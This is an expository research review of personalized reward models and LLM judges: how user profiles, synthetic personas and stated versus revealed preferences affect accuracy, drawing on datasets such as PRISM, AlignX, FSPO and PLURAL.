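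GPT-4 averaged 72.5% over four datasets, but one required little more than reading comprehension because one response openly reflected a trait in the profile. GPT-4 scored 94.6% on that dataset, 72.8% on PRISM, 63.5% on a US opinion survey and 59.1% on people's reactions to sad news stories.

Dong and colleagues then asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4's rating was at least 80, its accuracy was 80.4% on the opinion survey and 90.8% on PRISM. But only 16% of the survey cases and 12% of the PRISM cases were rated that high, and accuracy on the rest was 60.2% for the survey and 70.3% for PRISM. A reward model used in training can't set the uncertain cases aside as an evaluator can, because it has to score every case.

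A judge can be highly certain even when the profile is uninformative. Dong and colleagues cut the profiles down to one weak feature, the person's religion. On the opinion survey, GPT-4's high-certainty cases fell from 480 to 10, as expected if certainty depends on the profile. On PRISM they fell only from 120 to 92, and overall accuracy stayed at 72.7%. GPT-4 was evidently picking the generally better response and would have done about as well knowing almost nothing about the user.

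People find this task hard too. On 300 survey questions, the majority vote of three crowd workers who read the profile was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. But people may be much better than language models at noticing when an answer ignores something relevant about the user. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), human annotators caught 94.4% of such errors and the best reported language model caught 63.9%, although the comparison included only 36 errors.

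More context doesn't guarantee better judgments. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) had real users review personalized research reports, then gave four LLM judges the same background material and asked which parts the users had liked. None of the judges did better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer.

### Pasting in a history or planning from it

How the judge receives information about the user also matters. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a user's profile consists of ten earlier forum questions and the explanations the user posted with them. Inserting this text directly made reward models less accurate than giving them no profile. Most of these models were trained on plain questions and answers, and the user's old questions don't state what they want now.

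The researchers then trained a separate model, called a planner, to read the profile and the new question and write a list of likely criteria. Giving reward models this list instead of the profile restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without a profile. This result supports writing criteria before scoring. But the planner also reads the question, and many criteria can be guessed from the question alone. For example, one criterion for a question about a problem at work was communication with the asker's supervisor. Comparing this planner with one that never saw the profile would show how much the profile contributed.

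When given the true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct response 98–99% of the time. The same model had written one response to meet those criteria and the other to avoid them, so a high score was likely. The responses also differed in general quality. Human annotators rated the chosen ones about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6, which helps explain how models that aren't given a profile can score above 70%.

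Fine-tuning reward models with profile text in their input gave inconsistent gains. Across five methods and three subject areas, adding a profile improved 12 of 15 results with an 8B model but only 5 of 15 with a 3B model.

### Testing with the wrong profile

A profile can raise a judge's accuracy just by describing what most people like, as PLUS's summaries may have done. Or the judge may simply favor answers that look personal. *APM* (2026) tested the second possibility by telling a language model to write as if it knew the user well, but giving it no information about them. An LLM judge's personalization score for the answers rose by 369%.

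Giving the judge someone else's profile splits the profile's total effect into two parts:

true profile − no profile = (true profile − wrong profile) + (wrong profile − no profile).

The first part depends on whose profile it is. The second would appear with anybody's.

UXBench Pro applies this test to 1,000 requests based on the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. Each profile has seven broad facts about the user: age, education, region, life stage, device price, AI use and feedback habits. Assistants answered each request once with the profile and once without, and the fine-tuned judge mentioned earlier compared the answers.

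Without a profile, the judge preferred the unpersonalized answer in 62.5% of comparisons. With the user's true profile, it did so in 54.8%, a drop of 7.7 points. With a scrambled profile, the drop was about 3.3 points, so the other 4.4 points, or 57% of the drop, depended on having the right profile. This only partly supports Hong and colleagues' conclusion that matching the profile to the user explains the difference. The share that depended on the right profile was 66% for users who often give feedback and 34% for those who almost never do.

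The remaining 43% is ambiguous. Being given any profile, even a wrong one, may make the judge more tolerant of personalized wording. But some of it could also be genuine matching, because the profiles use a few broad categories and a scrambled profile may still be right about several of them.

Hong and colleagues also tested the judge on 800 pairs for which they knew the real user's choice. A profile with no meaningful content changed accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facts in the profile changed it by 7.3 points overall and by 17.4 points on pairs that differed mainly in style. The judge therefore responded to the profile's content, but a stricter test of whether it applied technical expertise correctly found no significant effect.

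The true profile helped mostly with style, raising the judge's accuracy on style pairs from 62.0% to 76.0%. It didn't help on pairs that depended on recognizing the user's current situation or underlying need, which the conversation often reveals. It can even distract a judge from evidence in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on underlying needs fell from 62.5% to 51.0% with the profile. Human annotators scored 80.7% on style, apparently without seeing profiles, so people could infer much of the information that the judge needed a profile to provide.

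A wrong profile can also make the right one look too valuable. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, studied this with a model that sorts news articles into categories after reading some of a user's past articles:

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

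The model seems to score 10.1 points higher with the user's own history than with a random user's, and it scores 2.3 points higher than a model that learned to work without any history. A random history misleads the model because it is usually about different subjects. Giving the model only the categories of the past articles reproduced 86% of the 10.1-point gap. For users absent from training, the user's own history had a 0.65-point advantage over a similar user's, though the true advantage could be zero.

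Sorting news is a different task from judging responses, but past conversations also reveal a user's topics along with their tastes. Liu and colleagues help control for this in *Less Is Personal* by using the comparable records. The problem is smaller in UXBench Pro, whose profiles contain broad traits instead of past conversations.

P-GenRM does read past comparisons, and the closest it comes to this control is a test that replaces the user's own history with those of eight similar users. This lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 on PRISM. The model therefore uses something specific to the user's history, but that could include topics as well as tastes. On PRISM, the replacement also took accuracy well below the pooled model's 63.3%, so the similar users' histories probably misled the judge, which would mean the 7.7-point drop overstates what the user's own history adds.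 A version of P-GenRM trained without histories would be a fairer baseline.

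## Training data from synthetic personas

Training a reward model that reads user descriptions requires many choices between responses, made by many people, and a description of each person. Few datasets have all of this. Chatbot Arena has choices but no profiles. PRISM has both but covers only 1,500 people, and *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) counts just nine participants from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early datasets for personalization typically relied on synthetic data instead.

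Synthetic personas are also always available to rate a new model's answers, whereas researchers can't easily return to PRISM's participants, who rated answers from 2023 models. This is one reason Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built theirs for *PERSONA*. The drawback is that no real person makes the choices.

### Where errors enter

In most pipelines, researchers sample attributes such as age and occupation, have a language model write a persona from them, generate questions with contrasting responses, label which response the persona would prefer, and filter the results.

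Sampling attributes one at a time can produce implausible people, such as a child who earns hundreds of thousands of dollars. Castricato and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from individual records in a US Census Bureau survey. They also had GPT-4 reject inconsistent profiles, which removed about 8.5%. The survey doesn't record personality or values, so they drew personality traits from published statistics, took core values and quirks from a handwritten list, and had GPT-4 fill in the rest. The demographics are realistic, but the connection between a persona's demographics and its values comes from chance or GPT-4's assumptions.

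Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn in *DEEPPERSONA* that language models tend to produce stereotyped and overly optimistic people when they fill in a profile freely. *DEEPPERSONA* instead takes age, gender, occupation and location from tables, then picks further attributes from a tree of about 8,500 extracted from chatbot conversations. Half of the picks are closely related to the persona's core traits, 30% are less closely related and 20% are remote, so an accountant also has traits that don't follow from the job. When these personas answered the World Values Survey, the gap between simulated and real answers shrank by 31.7%.

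The responses can also be too similar for a choice between them to reveal anything. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B answer each question ten times and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.94, where 1 means identical. It fell to 0.78 when the model first listed several viewpoints and answered from each one, and to 0.71 when several models wrote the answers. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints included watching videos and taking a class. The researchers suggest that videos suit younger people and classes suit older people or those with more money, which is the kind of assumption that can end up in the labels.

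Labels are unreliable when the persona doesn't include enough information to determine a preference. A persona with no stated diet might prefer vegan cake recipes in one pair and steakhouses in another. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o look for such cases, choose a preference at random and add a fact to the persona that would justify it. This lowered the average entropy of GPT-4o's labels from 0.64 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for a coin flip, to 0.13. GPT-4o would give the same label about 66% of the time at the first value and 97% at the second. However, its "random" choices may themselves follow stereotypes.

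For the final filter, Singh and colleagues showed the labeling model each pair in both orders and dropped the pairs where its choice changed. This removes errors, but it also removes pairs that the persona would find hard to decide, so the remaining choices are probably easier to predict than real users' choices.

### Four ways to decide what a persona prefers

Synthetic datasets differ most in how they determine the preferred response. In the table below, the Multifaceted Collection is the training data for the Janus models from *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) introduced AlignX.

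| Dataset | User descriptions | Response pairs | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONA | 1,586 personas based on census records | 317,200 | The one GPT-4 rewrote for the persona |
| Multifaceted Collection | 197,000 system messages | 66,000 | The one GPT-4 Turbo wrote for that message |
| AlignX | A profile assembled for each pair | 1.3 million | One that the researchers designated |
| FSPO | 1,500 personas in its broadest task | Over 1 million across three tasks | The one a language model chose as the persona |

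For PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues took 3,868 questions on divisive topics from PRISM and assigned them to personas at random. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so a model trained on PRISM could learn which groups ask about which subjects instead of which answers they prefer. GPT-4 answered each question without the persona, then rewrote its answer to reflect the persona's values. The researchers assumed the persona would prefer the rewrite, and GPT-4 chose the rewrite 96% of the time when it compared the two answers as the persona.

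Always using the rewrite as the chosen response is a poor design for training a reward model. The model can get nearly every pair right by recognizing text that GPT-4 has tailored to somebody, without using the persona. Using a rewrite for a different persona as the rejected response would remove this shortcut.

Castricato and colleagues also checked GPT-4's role-playing against people's. They asked 80 participants, four for each of 20 personas, to choose between responses to ten questions as their persona would. GPT-4's agreement with the majority choice was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If each response is chosen half the time, that means agreeing on 80–90% of pairs. Because the participants were role-playing too, the result shows only that GPT-4 interprets a persona much as other people do, and those people may share its stereotypes.

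The Multifaceted Collection avoids PERSONA's shortcut. For each of 66,000 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system messages with different preferences and a response to each. For example, one message for a coding question describes a mentor who offers several solutions to someone with basic programming knowledge. In each pair, the preferred response was written for the given message and the rejected one for another message. Both responses are tailored, so a model has to use the message to tell which is preferred. Without the message, Pitis and colleagues' Mistral reward model did little better than chance on test pairs of this form.

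The Janus researchers trained a 7B reward model on these pairs and used it to pick the best of 64 responses. GPT-4 Turbo scored the results from 1 to 5 with a rubric for each system message. The average score rose from 4.14 to 4.28 for one Janus model and from 4.24 to 4.31 for a stronger one. These gains are small given that the method generates 64 times as many responses. They also don't show that the reward model used the system message, because the comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model, which might also have picked better responses than average.

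Li and colleagues started from text that real people wrote. About 93% of the pairs in AlignX are replies to a Reddit post. A language model rated each reply on 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness, and the researchers paired replies with clearly different ratings and labeled one as preferred. They then assembled a user to match the preferred reply. The user's 16 past comments come from various Reddit users and have ratings similar to that reply's. A profile can also include past comparisons and a demographic description consistent with the same preferences.

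In one example, a parent asks for advice about a ten-year-old daughter with ADHD and learning difficulties. The preferred reply tells the parent to get professional help "instead of expecting miracles from strangers on the internet". The profile describes a young executive with low agreeableness who prefers direct communication. When asked which reply people would prefer, GPT-4o picked a more encouraging one.

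The million users in the paper's title are therefore composites who never chose between replies. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists AlignX's labels as AI rankings. Li and colleagues also required all parts of a profile to agree on at least one dimension on which the two replies differed, whereas a real user's history contains contradictions and irrelevant comments. They report that response generators trained on AlignX were 17.06% more accurate on average than existing models across four benchmarks. Given only two past interactions, these generators were 54% accurate, compared with 51% for existing models given 16, and both figures are close to chance.

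### Training on invented users and testing on real ones

FSPO is a more direct test of whether training on synthetic users helps real ones. It trains a response generator instead of a separate reward model. The generator takes a few of a user's past choices as input and learns, through a method similar to DPO, to make the response the user prefers more likely. It can also generate a description of the user first.

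Singh and colleagues argue that the training data must be both diverse and structured. They borrow the case for diversity from robotics, where engineers train robots in many randomized simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation. Structure means that each persona's choices are consistent and that different personas share some preferences. If every persona had unrelated tastes, learning about one would reveal nothing about the next. The researchers therefore regenerated data when personas disagreed too often.

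For synthetic users, an LLM judge preferred FSPO's answers to those of the untrained Llama 3.2 3B 82.6% of the time. Similar preference training without personalization won 72.4% of the time, so about two-thirds of FSPO's advantage came from generally better answers. When the FSPO model first wrote a description of the user, its win rate rose to 90.3%. The untrained model did about as well, at 90.9%, when its prompt included the persona's true description. Evidently, even a small chat model could use such a description and had mainly lacked the information in it.

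For the human study, which used 11 questions, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, evenly split across genders and continents. The participants chose between pairs of responses, which gave FSPO its examples. They then compared FSPO's answers to new questions with answers from a baseline model, in random order. Participants preferred FSPO's answers 68.2% of the time over the untrained model's, and 72.3% of the time over those of a model fine-tuned on the synthetic responses without preference training.

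This study is valuable because real people judged answers meant for them. But it didn't include the unpersonalized model trained on the same kind of preferences. That model had beaten the untrained one 72.4% of the time with synthetic users, so general improvement could explain all of the 68.2% win rate with real ones. Showing participants an answer personalized for someone else would have separated the effect of personalization from general improvement. The questions also covered mild topics such as travel, because the researchers left out value-laden ones, where stereotypes could do more harm.

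FSPO takes a list of choices as input, which probably helps it transfer to real users because the list looks the same whether a persona or a person made the choices. Singh and colleagues chose this limited representation partly for that reason. Written profiles differ more between personas and people, since GPT-4o writes a full, consistent paragraph about a persona, while a real user may type one vague line. The human study is therefore only indirect evidence about reward models that read profiles.

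### Learning a language model's idea of people

The main objection to synthetic labels is that a reward model trained on them learns a language model's predictions of people's preferences, which may differ from what those people want. The language model may get a group's average preference wrong, or get the average right but assign it to everyone in the group.

Suppose 60% of retired people prefer the more detailed of two answers. A reward model trained on labels from real retirees would learn a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favor of the detailed answer. A language model asked to label the pair as a retired person would might choose that answer 97% of the time, and a reward model trained on its labels would learn a gap of ln(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5. Both reward models would predict real retirees' choices with 60% accuracy, but the one with the larger gap would have an average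 log loss of 1.42, about twice the loss from giving each answer a 50% chance.

The larger gap also makes the model harder to correct. If a retired user adds "keep it brief", the request may not outweigh a gap of 3.5, and the model then follows the stereotype instead of the request. Adding facts to the persona, as Singh and colleagues did, reduces this risk because the label can then depend on a stated preference instead of age.

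PLURAL tests the value of using real people's answers. Agarwal and colleagues took a representative sample of 100 people from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fits the person's values and one that conflicts with them. They then used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. These models generate responses for a country and don't take individual profiles as input.

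The test has 900 dilemmas covering nine cultural dimensions. An LLM judge scores the model's answers from 1 to 7, and the error is the average distance from the country's scores in a separate survey of managers. For India, Agarwal and colleagues also trained a model on data from PersonaHub, a large collection of short synthetic personas, using the same generation process:

| Training data for India | Error | Change |
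|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| 5,000 pairs from PersonaHub personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 pairs from survey answers | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| Full survey-based data (18,096 pairs) | 0.943 | −27.7% |

Language models wrote all of the training text. With PersonaHub they had to guess what each person valued, but with the survey they had the person's answers. Training on text based on the answers reduced the error about two and a half times as much as training on text based on the guesses, which supports the objection.

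However, this is one comparison in one country, and it may make ungrounded personas look worse than they are. PersonaHub's personas are brief and say little about values. Agarwal and colleagues selected those containing the string "india", which could include a British historian of India and perhaps someone from Indiana. The test also measures the match to a national average, which favors data from a nationally representative sample.

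The PLURAL data preserved variation within countries well. Agarwal and colleagues represented each respondent by the average difference between the preferred and rejected responses, and compared the distances between people from the same country with those in the original survey. The two distributions differed by only about 5% of the average distance. But training removed most of the variation between countries. The five countries' true profiles were 0.494 points apart on average, while the trained models were only 0.089 apart, or 18% as much. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses instead of DPO kept up to 30%, so some of the loss comes from the training method. A reward model might not lose variation in the same way, since it scores responses instead of writing them.

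A model can match a country's values and still misjudge an individual. In one comparison, 104 people from India, Brazil and Japan said which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. They favored the PLURAL-trained model over the untrained one with an estimated probability of 66%, but this doesn't show which answer they would have wanted themselves. One participant said that Japanese society emphasizes harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A reward model that relied on the description "the user is Japanese" would probably misjudge this person's preferences.

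Widely used persona collections also don't match real populations. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 72B complete a personality questionnaire as personas from six public collections, and compared the results with answers from a million people. On one distance measure, where zero is a perfect match, Qwen scored 0.369 with no persona, 0.342 with AlignX's personas and 0.298 with PersonaHub's. Some of this mismatch may come from Qwen's role-playing rather than the personas.

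Hu and colleagues' remedy starts by giving each persona a weight:

weight = frequency of its answers among real people / frequency among personas.

If a pattern of answers is four times as common among people as among personas, personas with that pattern get a weight of 4. The researchers keep the 70% of personas with the highest weights, then sample from them to match the human data more closely. This can correct the proportions of different kinds of people in a collection but can't add kinds that are missing.

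Researchers often don't discuss these problems. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43% targeted an unspecified general population. Sixty percent used artificial interactions, such as telling the model to suppose that a person is politically liberal, which real users rarely do. A third reused an existing persona dataset unchanged, so flaws in a popular dataset can spread to many studies. The review covers many uses of personas and doesn't measure how these choices affect accuracy.

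*Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) uses 50 personas with 200 pairs each and acknowledges that these personas are a biased sample of humanity. The researchers chose each persona to differ clearly from at least one other, which makes disagreements easier to study but probably exaggerates how sharply people differ.

### Whether the personas need to be realistic

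One reply is that synthetic data only need to teach a reward model to judge responses against a description. If each retired user states their own preferences, the model doesn't have to predict what retired people want. The personas can then be unrealistic, like the simulated rooms used to train robots, provided that they are varied and the labels follow from the descriptions.

The Janus experiments give this reply some support. The researchers trained the same 7B model twice on the same kind of varied responses, once with the system messages that explained them and once without. On 921 test cases with new system messages, the model trained with the messages scored 4.17 out of 5 and the one trained without them scored 4.01. A model trained on generally helpful responses scored 3.88. Learning from explicit descriptions therefore helped with descriptions the model hadn't seen. But a language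 model helped write the test messages and GPT-4 Turbo scored the responses, so the test doesn't show that the benefit extends to descriptions real users write.

How well synthetic personas work as training data depends on what the description contains. A language model can correctly label which response suits "keep it brief" without any information about the person. Scoring a response for "a 70-year-old farmer in Zimbabwe" requires facts about people, but synthetic labels contain a language model's guesses. Developers could therefore use synthetic personas for stated preferences and leave out response pairs whose labels depend only on demographics.

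The earlier test on Chatbot Arena votes is the closest test of the reply with a reward model. Training on the synthetic RPR data helped only if GPT-4 had seen the vote before writing the criterion. The ability to use a description transferred from synthetic data to real choices, but a user's own profile is rarely as informative as a criterion written with knowledge of the vote.

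## Whether stated preferences predict what people choose

Users' stated preferences, which they give in a survey, a settings page or free text, sometimes disagree with their revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices and ratings. A reward model conditioned on a user's own description takes stated preferences as input and is usually tested against the user's choices.

The model can therefore be trained to follow the description or to predict what the person chooses. These goals would conflict if, for example, people who write "keep it brief" picked the longer of two answers 60% of the time. A model that always followed the description would score the shorter answer higher and predict only 40% of their choices. A model trained on those choices would learn to favor the longer answer, contrary to what these users asked for. Synthetic data such as RPR train a model to follow the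 description, because the labels are derived from the text, while PRISM's ratings train it to predict what people choose.

Stated preferences can fail to predict choices for three reasons. First, people may not know what drives their choices, in which case a developer should observe those choices instead of asking. Second, people may know but describe their preferences too abstractly to distinguish between the responses. For example, a request for factual answers doesn't help a model choose between two factual ones. Better questions would help in this case. Third, the description may be informative but the model may fail to use it, in which case the model needs better training.

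*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 argument that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgments, so they explain them with plausible theories of what should have mattered. Such theories can still be right, and studies that compare the weights people report with the weights estimated from their judgments find that people have partial insight into their own judgments.

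### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on chatbot responses, using 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants. Every rated response answers the opening question of a conversation, so comparing ratings within a conversation holds the person and the question constant.

The researchers used simple programs to measure twelve features of each response. They designed seven of these to match attributes that participants had rated for importance before their first conversation. The measure for factuality, for example, counts numbers and capitalized words, and the measure for safety counts phrases such as "be careful". The other five features, including length and the use of lists, had no counterpart in the survey. For the seven matched features, the model is

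rating = constant for the conversation + Σ (βₖ + γₖSₖ) xₖ + effects of the model and screen position.

Here xₖ is the amount of feature k in the response, and βₖ is the average weight that participants give it. Sₖ is how important this participant said the matching attribute was, relative to the other attributes. If people reward what they say they value, γₖ should be positive.

Length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. Relevance to the question added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93, while refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers lowered the score by 2.14. Stated priorities made almost no difference to these weights. The average γ was 0.09 points (standard error 0.08), which is consistent with zero.

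This result may reflect crude measures rather than people not knowing what they like. Participants also rated their chosen response on each attribute, and their ratings of how factual it was barely correlated with its count of numbers and capitalized words. They correlated more with its length. Someone who says they value facts and then favors longer answers may be acting on that preference, because longer answers seem more factual to them.

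Chen and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on people's perceptions. For each attribute, they averaged other participants' ratings of a model and gave that score to all of the model's responses. With these scores, the average γ rose to 0.93 (standard error 0.23). Participants who gave more priority to safety, for example, tended to give relatively higher ratings to models that other people found safe.

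General quality doesn't explain this result. When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the average fell to −0.06. When they removed each model's overall quality from its scores, a smaller but statistically significant 0.29 remained. Some of the advantage over the text measures may come from averaging, since a score based on many raters is more reliable than a word count for a single response. The scores for different attributes also correlate at 0.92 across the 21 models, which makes the attributes hard to separate.

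This is good evidence that people have some idea what they like. They seem to describe their impressions of a response, which a program that counts words and phrases can't measure well. A reward model built on a language model may do better, because it can represent whether a response "seems factual" more closely than a count of the numbers in it can.

The reasons people gave for particular choices fit this account. After each conversation, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing the response. These ratings closely tracked how well they thought the response did on that attribute, but hardly tracked the measured features. However, participants gave both ratings at the same time and in similar words, so some of the agreement may come from people repeating themselves.

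### Requests for shorter or longer answers

The relative priority participants gave each of the seven attributes didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but their direct requests about length did. Chen and colleagues searched the comments participants could write after each conversation and found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers and 24% asked for longer ones.

Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their choices, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The weight was an estimated 6.16 points lower for someone who always asked for shorter answers than for someone who never mentioned length. Since the average weight was 5.56, even someone who always asked for shorter answers would be roughly indifferent to length. When only requests from earlier conversations were counted, the difference was 3.50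 points, so that person would still favor longer answers.

These figures extrapolate well beyond what most participants did, and the search found only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have identified. PRISM's responses are also very short, with a median of 57 words. Someone who dislikes 600-word essays may well prefer 70 words to 40, so a person can ask for brevity and then pick the longer answer without contradicting themselves.

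The requests may have been informative partly because people wrote them after reading actual answers. Someone filling in a settings page before their first conversation has less experience to draw on, but a developer would probably still learn more by asking them directly about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

### Why the statements added so little to predictions

A statement can have a real connection with someone's choices and still do little to predict them. Chen and colleagues started with a pooled model that used the response's features and put 65.8% of held-out pairs in the right order. They then added different kinds of information about the participant:

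| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add importance ratings, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Add importance ratings, applied to others' perceptions of each model | +0.02 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add the participant's own feature weights from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add the participant's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
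| Add similarity to the participant's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Add comments from other conversations, including requests about length | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

The best personal information added 0.13 points, while a better pooled model added more than eight times as much. Only the gains from comments and from the better pooled model were clearly above zero, and the researchers didn't correct the gain from comments for having tried twelve kinds of information. A personalized reward model that beats a weak pooled model may therefore have learned very little about individuals.

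In the table, past ratings did no better than comments, so it doesn't show that choices are better than statements. There was too little data of either kind. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers. But participants had a median of six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations correlated at only about 0.02 with those from the other half. The correlation was almost as low in simulations with real differences of this size built in.

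The predictors were also much simpler than a reward model that reads text. They used a participant's written wishes only to measure how similar the text was in meaning to each response. By that measure, "don't lecture me about ethics" may be similar to a lecture about ethics. On PRISM, the language model P-GenRM beat a pooled model by two to three points, although it may have had participants' survey answers. The small gains in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much a more capable model could gain from the same text. The data are from 2023 models, and participants stated their priorities only once.

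A follow-up study with the same people also suggests that personal data add little. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants about two years later to compare chatbots without knowing which was which. A chatbot trained on each person's earlier ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's. Some participants' tastes may have changed, which would make their old ratings less useful.

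### Stating a preference or showing it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared statements and choices directly, using gambles instead of chatbot responses. They had 267 US adults choose between two lotteries 13 times. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. They then made their own choices in 13 new pairs of similar lotteries. The agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

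Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices correctly 71% of the time from the instructions and 74% of the time from the first 13 choices. With no information about the person, it was right 65% of the time, so the instructions provided about two-thirds of the improvement that the choices did. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. With two easy choices, which most people would make the same way, it was right only 68% of the time.

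Past choices and instructions led to different predictions in 25% of cases. Each pair has only two options, so exactly one prediction was right in each disagreement. The three-point lead for past choices therefore means that they were right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements and the instructions in 11. Relying only on past choices would still give the wrong prediction in about 44% of disagreements.

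When Claude wrote a description from a participant's 13 choices, predictions based on it were right 73% of the time, about as often as predictions based on the choices themselves, so text itself wasn't the obstacle. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own instructions, and referred much more often to a lottery's expected value. Most participants evidently left out information that words could have conveyed. Accuracy also depends on who writes the description. In a repeat of the analysis with GPT-5.4, the model's own descriptions reached only 71%, no better than the instructions people wrote.

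Some preferences are harder to put into words than others. Many people prefer a sure payment to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger payment to a 25% chance of the smaller one. In standard theory, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change the choice. Among participants who showed no patterns of this kind, predictions based on their choices did only one point better than predictions based on their instructions, a difference that could be noise. The gap grew by about 1.5 points with each such pattern a participant showed, up to four patterns. People who weigh probabilities in an unusual way may do so consistently without being able to describe it.

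Participants also had to decide whether the agent should use their choices or their instructions. Excluding ties, 56% picked the option that predicted better, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But with only 13 test questions, a single question changes accuracy by almost eight points, so luck partly determined which option predicted better for a given person.

Results will probably differ for chat. A lottery consists of a few amounts and probabilities, and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Chatbot responses differ in many ways, such as content, tone, length and accuracy, so it is harder to tell from one choice why the user made it. A preference about one topic may also not carry over to another. Moreover, anyone can write "no bullet points", whereas an attitude to risk is difficult to express without technical vocabulary. In chat, two choices are therefore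 unlikely to predict later choices as well as a good written request, though they may do better than a vague one.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Choosing between passages of fiction is closer to judging chatbot responses. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 readers about their habits, favorite genres and what they value in a text. Each reader then compared 100 pairs of excerpts, each about 150 words long. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other 10 with 75.8% accuracy, while models that used the survey answers mostly scored between 50% and 63%. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use.

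The gap is probably much smaller than these numbers suggest. The researchers tested the 75.8% model on a set of at most ten pairs after each of ten passes through the training data, and reported its best result. A model that made new random guesses after each pass would average about 74% under this procedure. Successive passes give similar predictions, so the procedure inflated the actual score by less than this, but the effect could still be large. A simpler model of each reader's choices scored about 62% without selecting the best pass.

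A fairer comparison gives the same language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, different information about each person. It scored 61.4% with a person's survey answers and demographics, 61.4% with a SynthesizeMe profile based on 90 of their choices, and 61.3% with both. The survey information was therefore as useful as the profile. However, o4-mini also predicted the majority's choices about as well as the best trained model without any information about readers, so much of its accuracy in all three cases may come from knowing general taste. Testing it on individual readers' choices without the survey information or the profile would show how much each added.

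The survey also asked about things that rarely distinguish two short excerpts. Knowing that someone reads to relax, or likes surprising plots, does little to predict which of two 150-word passages they will prefer. A model trained on a few dozen readers also has too few examples to learn what such answers imply. Chung and colleagues suggest both explanations, and add that some of what readers said about themselves may have contradicted their choices.

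Even a better survey might miss some of what people like. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) estimates how much of people's shared preferences can be put into words. The researchers collected real decisions, such as upvotes, prizes and paper acceptances, and trained one model to predict them from the texts themselves. They then had language models search for written criteria and score the texts on them, and trained a second model to predict the decisions from those scores. The difference in how well the two models predict the decisions estimates what the criteria leave out.

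Written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. These figures cover only tastes that people share, since the study treats individual taste as part of the noise. The criteria also came from an extensive search, so a user typing a few sentences would presumably capture less, although they only have to describe their own taste.

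### Emoji, links and length

Some of the largest differences between users are easy to name. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed about 115,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They assumed that users' tastes for each feature follow a bell curve, then estimated each curve's center and width.

The average user slightly likes emoji, but an estimated 46% dislike them, and 42% prefer a response without a table. Users differ most on links. Someone whose preference for links is one standard deviation above the average would choose a response with a link over an otherwise identical one about 81% of the time, compared with about 17% for someone one standard deviation below. Only 9% of users prefer shorter answers, about the same share as PRISM's ratings imply, even though Arena's responses are many times longer.

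Some users like emoji or links and others dislike them, so a reward model pooled across users can't satisfy both groups. One line of text would identify which group a user is in. However, links and tables appear in only about 5% of responses, so knowing whether a user likes them would rarely affect a score.

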